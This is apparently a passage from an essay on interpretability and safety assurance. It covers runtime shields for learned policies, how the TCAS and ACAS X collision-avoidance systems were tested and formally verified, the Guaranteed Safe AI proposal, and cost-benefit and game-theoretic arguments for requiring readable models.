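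Take an invented craft that moves only up and down. It gains 2 meters per second of falling speed in every second with the engine off, and loses 2 in every second with the engine on. From a falling speed of *v*, it needs *v*²/4 meters to stop, so *S* contains every state in which the craft is at least that high. Suppose the network wants to leave the engine off for the next second:

| Now | After one second with the engine off | Height needed to stop | Shield's decision |
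|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m up, falling at 10 m/s | 49 m up, falling at 12 m/s | 36 m | Allow it |
| 30 m up, falling at 10 m/s | 19 m up, falling at 12 m/s | 36 m | Fire the engine |

In the second row, the craft would still be 19 meters up after one second, so a rule that checked only that second would allow the action. After that, even full braking could not prevent a crash.

Anyone who knows some physics can check this shield, and the network inside it can be as complicated as its designers like. Performance falls only when the shield blocks an action that would have turned out well. This happens more often if *S* is too small. For example, if the designers assumed that the engine slows the craft by only 1 meter per second each second, the shield would require twice the height, and the craft would have to descend more slowly.

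Finding *S* was easy because two numbers describe the craft and its motion follows a simple formula. Gymnasium's lander has six continuous inputs, and dividing each into 100 ranges gives a trillion combinations. Finding *S* is harder still when safety depends on wind, worn parts or what other people do. If a designer plans for everything other people might do, hardly any state may count as safe, but ruling out unlikely behavior may exclude something that later causes an accident.

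*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates building a shield for small grid worlds. In one, the agent can slip into lava, and in the other, an opponent tries to catch it. The program writes a formal description of the grid and computes the shield once, before training. Because slipping is random, users set a threshold for how much risk the shield allows. They don't have to read the description, which saves effort, but the shield's guarantee then depends on a description that perhaps no one has checked.

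### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation regulators have already had to decide whether to replace hand-written safety rules with something people can't read. Since the 1990s, large aircraft have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it chooses its advice:

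1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, issue advice.
2. Project a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and pick the direction that gives more separation.
3. Among the possible instructions in that direction, choose the mildest one that gives enough vertical separation, such as 400 feet.

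These steps are easy to follow, and people can read TCAS one decision at a time, but the full system is hard to read as a whole. It adds many more rules for poor sensor readings, changes of advice and encounters with several aircraft, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the rest. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes.

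In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected the first aircraft's descent and told the second crew to climb. Engineers later added a fix for this situation.

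The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of costs that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers write down how likely aircraft and pilots are to move in various ways, and set a large cost for a near-collision and small costs for disturbing the pilots. The computer works backward from the moment of a possible collision and finds the expected cost of each instruction in each situation. With invented costs of 10,000 for a near-collision and 10 for an alert:

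```
               chance of near-collision    expected cost
stay silent            0.20%               0.0020 × 10,000       = 20
advise a climb         0.05%               0.0005 × 10,000 + 10  = 15
```

The system advises a climb here. If the chance without advice were only 0.10%, giving no advice would carry a penalty of 10, and the system would give none, because every instruction carries at least the penalty for an alert.

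The ACAS X table has tens of millions of entries, so nobody can read through everything the system will do. But people can still read and debate the much shorter list of assumptions about pilots and penalties that define what it aims for.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reprint the results of simulations that compared TCAS with ACAS X. A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically:

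| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per million encounters, set of 6 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| Near-collisions per million encounters, set of 75 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Near-collisions per million encounters, set of 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Aircraft alerted in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Cases where the advice changed direction | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

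The alert count matters for safety too, because pilots may come to distrust a system that often alerts them needlessly. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in American records came during normal operations.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found similar differences in European traffic. It puts the safety benefit of ACAS X 16% to 24% above TCAS's when pilots follow the advice, and about 47% above when one pilot doesn't, as at Überlingen. ACAS X also gave about 60% fewer instructions. TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a system, but the difference was a tenth the size of ACAS X's overall benefit.

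These figures don't measure the representation gap, because TCAS and ACAS X differ in more than form. People wrote the TCAS rules by hand, starting when computers were far too slow to calculate a table like ACAS X's, and TCAS treats each sensor reading as exact while ACAS X allows for error. A modern search might find a short program that does much better than TCAS. But regulators had to choose between the systems that existed, and requiring the readable one, TCAS, would have meant more near-collisions and twice as many alerts.

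### How regulators checked the table

ACAS X went through years of testing before regulators accepted it. Its developers used nine months of American radar records to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, then simulated millions of encounters. Lee and colleagues also used a program to search each of 100 simulated encounters for the most likely pilot behavior that would end in a near-collision. It found such behavior in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft passed through each other's altitude after the advice came but before the pilots reacted. Because the program searched for rare combinations, these results don't imply an 18% failure rate. This kind of search needs no access to the system's internals, so it works on a table or a network as well as on rules.

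Researchers also tried to prove that the advice was safe. Checking the table directly would require going through at least half a trillion cases, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead wrote formulas for the positions and speeds at which each instruction is safe. They proved with a computer that a pilot who follows the instruction under those conditions avoids a near-collision. They compared the table's advice with the formulas, point by point, and sent the mismatches to the developers.

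Their safe regions serve the same purpose as the set *S* in a shield, but they used the regions to check the table in advance, not to override it in flight. Finding and proving the regions was slow. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which derives such regions automatically, estimates that the earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

The proof also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows the advice. Cleaveland and colleagues later proved that a safe maneuver exists even if the other aircraft changes course, within limits. A proof that assumes the pilot follows the advice would not cover the Überlingen collision, where one crew did not follow it.

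Test pilots flew 279 planned encounters using ACAS X, and airline pilots then used it for nine months in ordinary traffic. Both rounds revealed problems that the developers had to fix, Katz and colleagues report. An American standards body accepted ACAS X in 2018. After a collision near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended making it mandatory, according to The Air Current.

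This is good evidence that regulators can approve a policy nobody can read in full. But collision avoidance is an unusually favorable case, with advantages that chatbots and household robots lack. Everyone agrees on what counts as an accident, a few numbers describe each encounter, and decades of radar records show how aircraft behave. The system can give fewer than 20 different instructions, and a pilot carries them out.

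### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. Developers would have to show that a system above some level of risk or capability is safe before using it. The AI could remain opaque, but three other things would have to be checkable. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification under the world model, or a proven limit on the probability of harm.

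The collision-avoidance proof has all three parts:

| Part | In the proof about ACAS X |
|---|---|
| World model | Equations of flight, and a pilot who obeys within five seconds |
| Safety specification | The aircraft never come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically |
| Verifier | A computer program that checks the proof |

Critics have the most doubts about the world model. The aircraft model fits on a page, but it omitted the behavior that led to the Überlingen collision. A system that advises millions of people would need a model of human psychology, and one that designs new molecules would need a model of cell biology. Nobody has a model of either that is accurate enough to support a proof. The specification is also harder to write for these systems, because "do no serious harm to people" leaves much more to define than "no two aircraft within 500 feet."

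Defenders can reply that a proof doesn't need to describe the whole world. A specification could cover only what a program may do inside a computer, such as which files it can change. Designers wrote the rules there, so they know them exactly, and even a partial guarantee would rule out some accidents. That is reasonable for software, but it gives up the broader promise of proving that a system is safe in the outside world.

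*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that such systems could plausibly stay competitive with ones that have no guarantees. Since then, AI has become much better at writing proofs, which makes the verifier's job easier, but world models have improved less. The demonstrations of the June 2026 shielding tool use small grids, and the proofs about aircraft still assume limits on how the other aircraft can move. For now, the approach suits machines with simple, well-understood surroundings better than the general-purpose systems that worry its supporters most.

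### When the restriction pays

Requiring a readable policy makes sense if the extra errors that people catch would have done more harm than the lost performance does:

```
chance of a serious flaw × extra chance of catching it × harm it would do  >  harm from lost performance
```

The harms and benefits of requiring a checkable form have to be measured in the same unit, which in medicine can be lives. Suppose that 5,000 of a hospital network's patients get dangerously worse each year. A neural network would detect 3,500 of them in time and a readable model 3,300. If early treatment saves one in 20 of the patients detected, ten more patients would die each year with the readable model than with the neural network.

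Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the network has learned something dangerous, like the model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Such a flaw would kill 100 patients before anyone noticed. If a readable form raises the chance of catching it in advance by 40 percentage points, then on average:

```
lives saved by catching the flaw   = 0.20 × 0.40 × 100  =  8
lives lost to missed patients      = 200 / 20           = 10
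```

In the first year, the restriction causes two more deaths than it prevents. It would prevent as many as it causes if readers raised the chance of catching the flaw by 50 percentage points. If the readable model missed only 100 more patients than the network, the restriction would cause five deaths and prevent eight.

The case for the restriction weakens further if the hospitals keep the same model for years, because missed patients lead to another ten deaths every year, while people can catch the flaw only once. Frequent updates strengthen the case for it, because each new version may bring new flaws.

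The extra chance of catching a flaw is the hardest number to estimate. In experiments, people who saw a model's weights were often no better at noticing its mistakes, though none of them were trained inspectors. If stress tests and trial runs would already catch 70% of such flaws, people reading the policy can add at most 30 percentage points, which saves six lives in this example. Better shields or tests therefore weaken the case for a readable policy.

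Some cases are easy to judge. The three rules for predicting arrests lose no accuracy compared with COMPAS, so catching even one error makes them worthwhile. The choice is also easy if a flaw could kill 10,000 people, because raising the chance of catching it by one percentage point would save 20 lives on average, twice as many as would be lost through missed patients.

The most capable systems have no readable version, so strict rules for the most dangerous systems may be harder to justify than that calculation suggests. A law that required a language model to take the form of a short program would in effect ban it, and everything the model is useful for would be lost. A ban may still be right if the danger is great enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban. Otherwise it makes more sense to check the model's outputs or limit its actions.

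### Competition between developers

A restriction may be good for society without any company wanting to adopt it alone. In an invented market, two companies each earn 50. Restricting a product costs its maker 5. A company that restricts its product while its rival doesn't also loses 25 in sales to the rival. If neither does, accidents cost each company 10 in lost trust, and if only one does, they cost each company 5:

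| | Earnings with a restricted product | Earnings with an unrestricted product |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restricts its product | 45 | 70 |
| Rival doesn't | 15 | 40 |

Each company earns more without the restriction, whatever its rival does. Both therefore leave their products unrestricted and earn 40 each, although each would earn 45 if both restricted their products. A law that binds both would make them better off, even before counting the benefit to the public.

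Rudin also argues that companies selling risk scores have little reason to offer readable models, because they charge for each prediction and few customers would pay for three rules that anyone can copy. The companies lose nothing from their mistakes, even if a typing error makes a prisoner serve extra years. These incentives are the only obstacle to readable models that she sees no way around except through policy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then making it public.

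A law can remove the competitive advantage of skipping a safety measure. The United States requires TCAS on all turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying without it. This is harder with software that companies can sell from abroad. Unless a national law also covers what software people in the country may use, it may just move customers to foreign systems.

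A required form is at least easy to enforce. An inspector can tell at a glance whether a model is a points score with ten items, but may need months to decide whether a network is "sufficiently transparent". Laws that require good behavior instead of a particular form depend on detailed technical standards. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because those standards weren't ready, so companies that compete in Europe still don't have to meet those duties.
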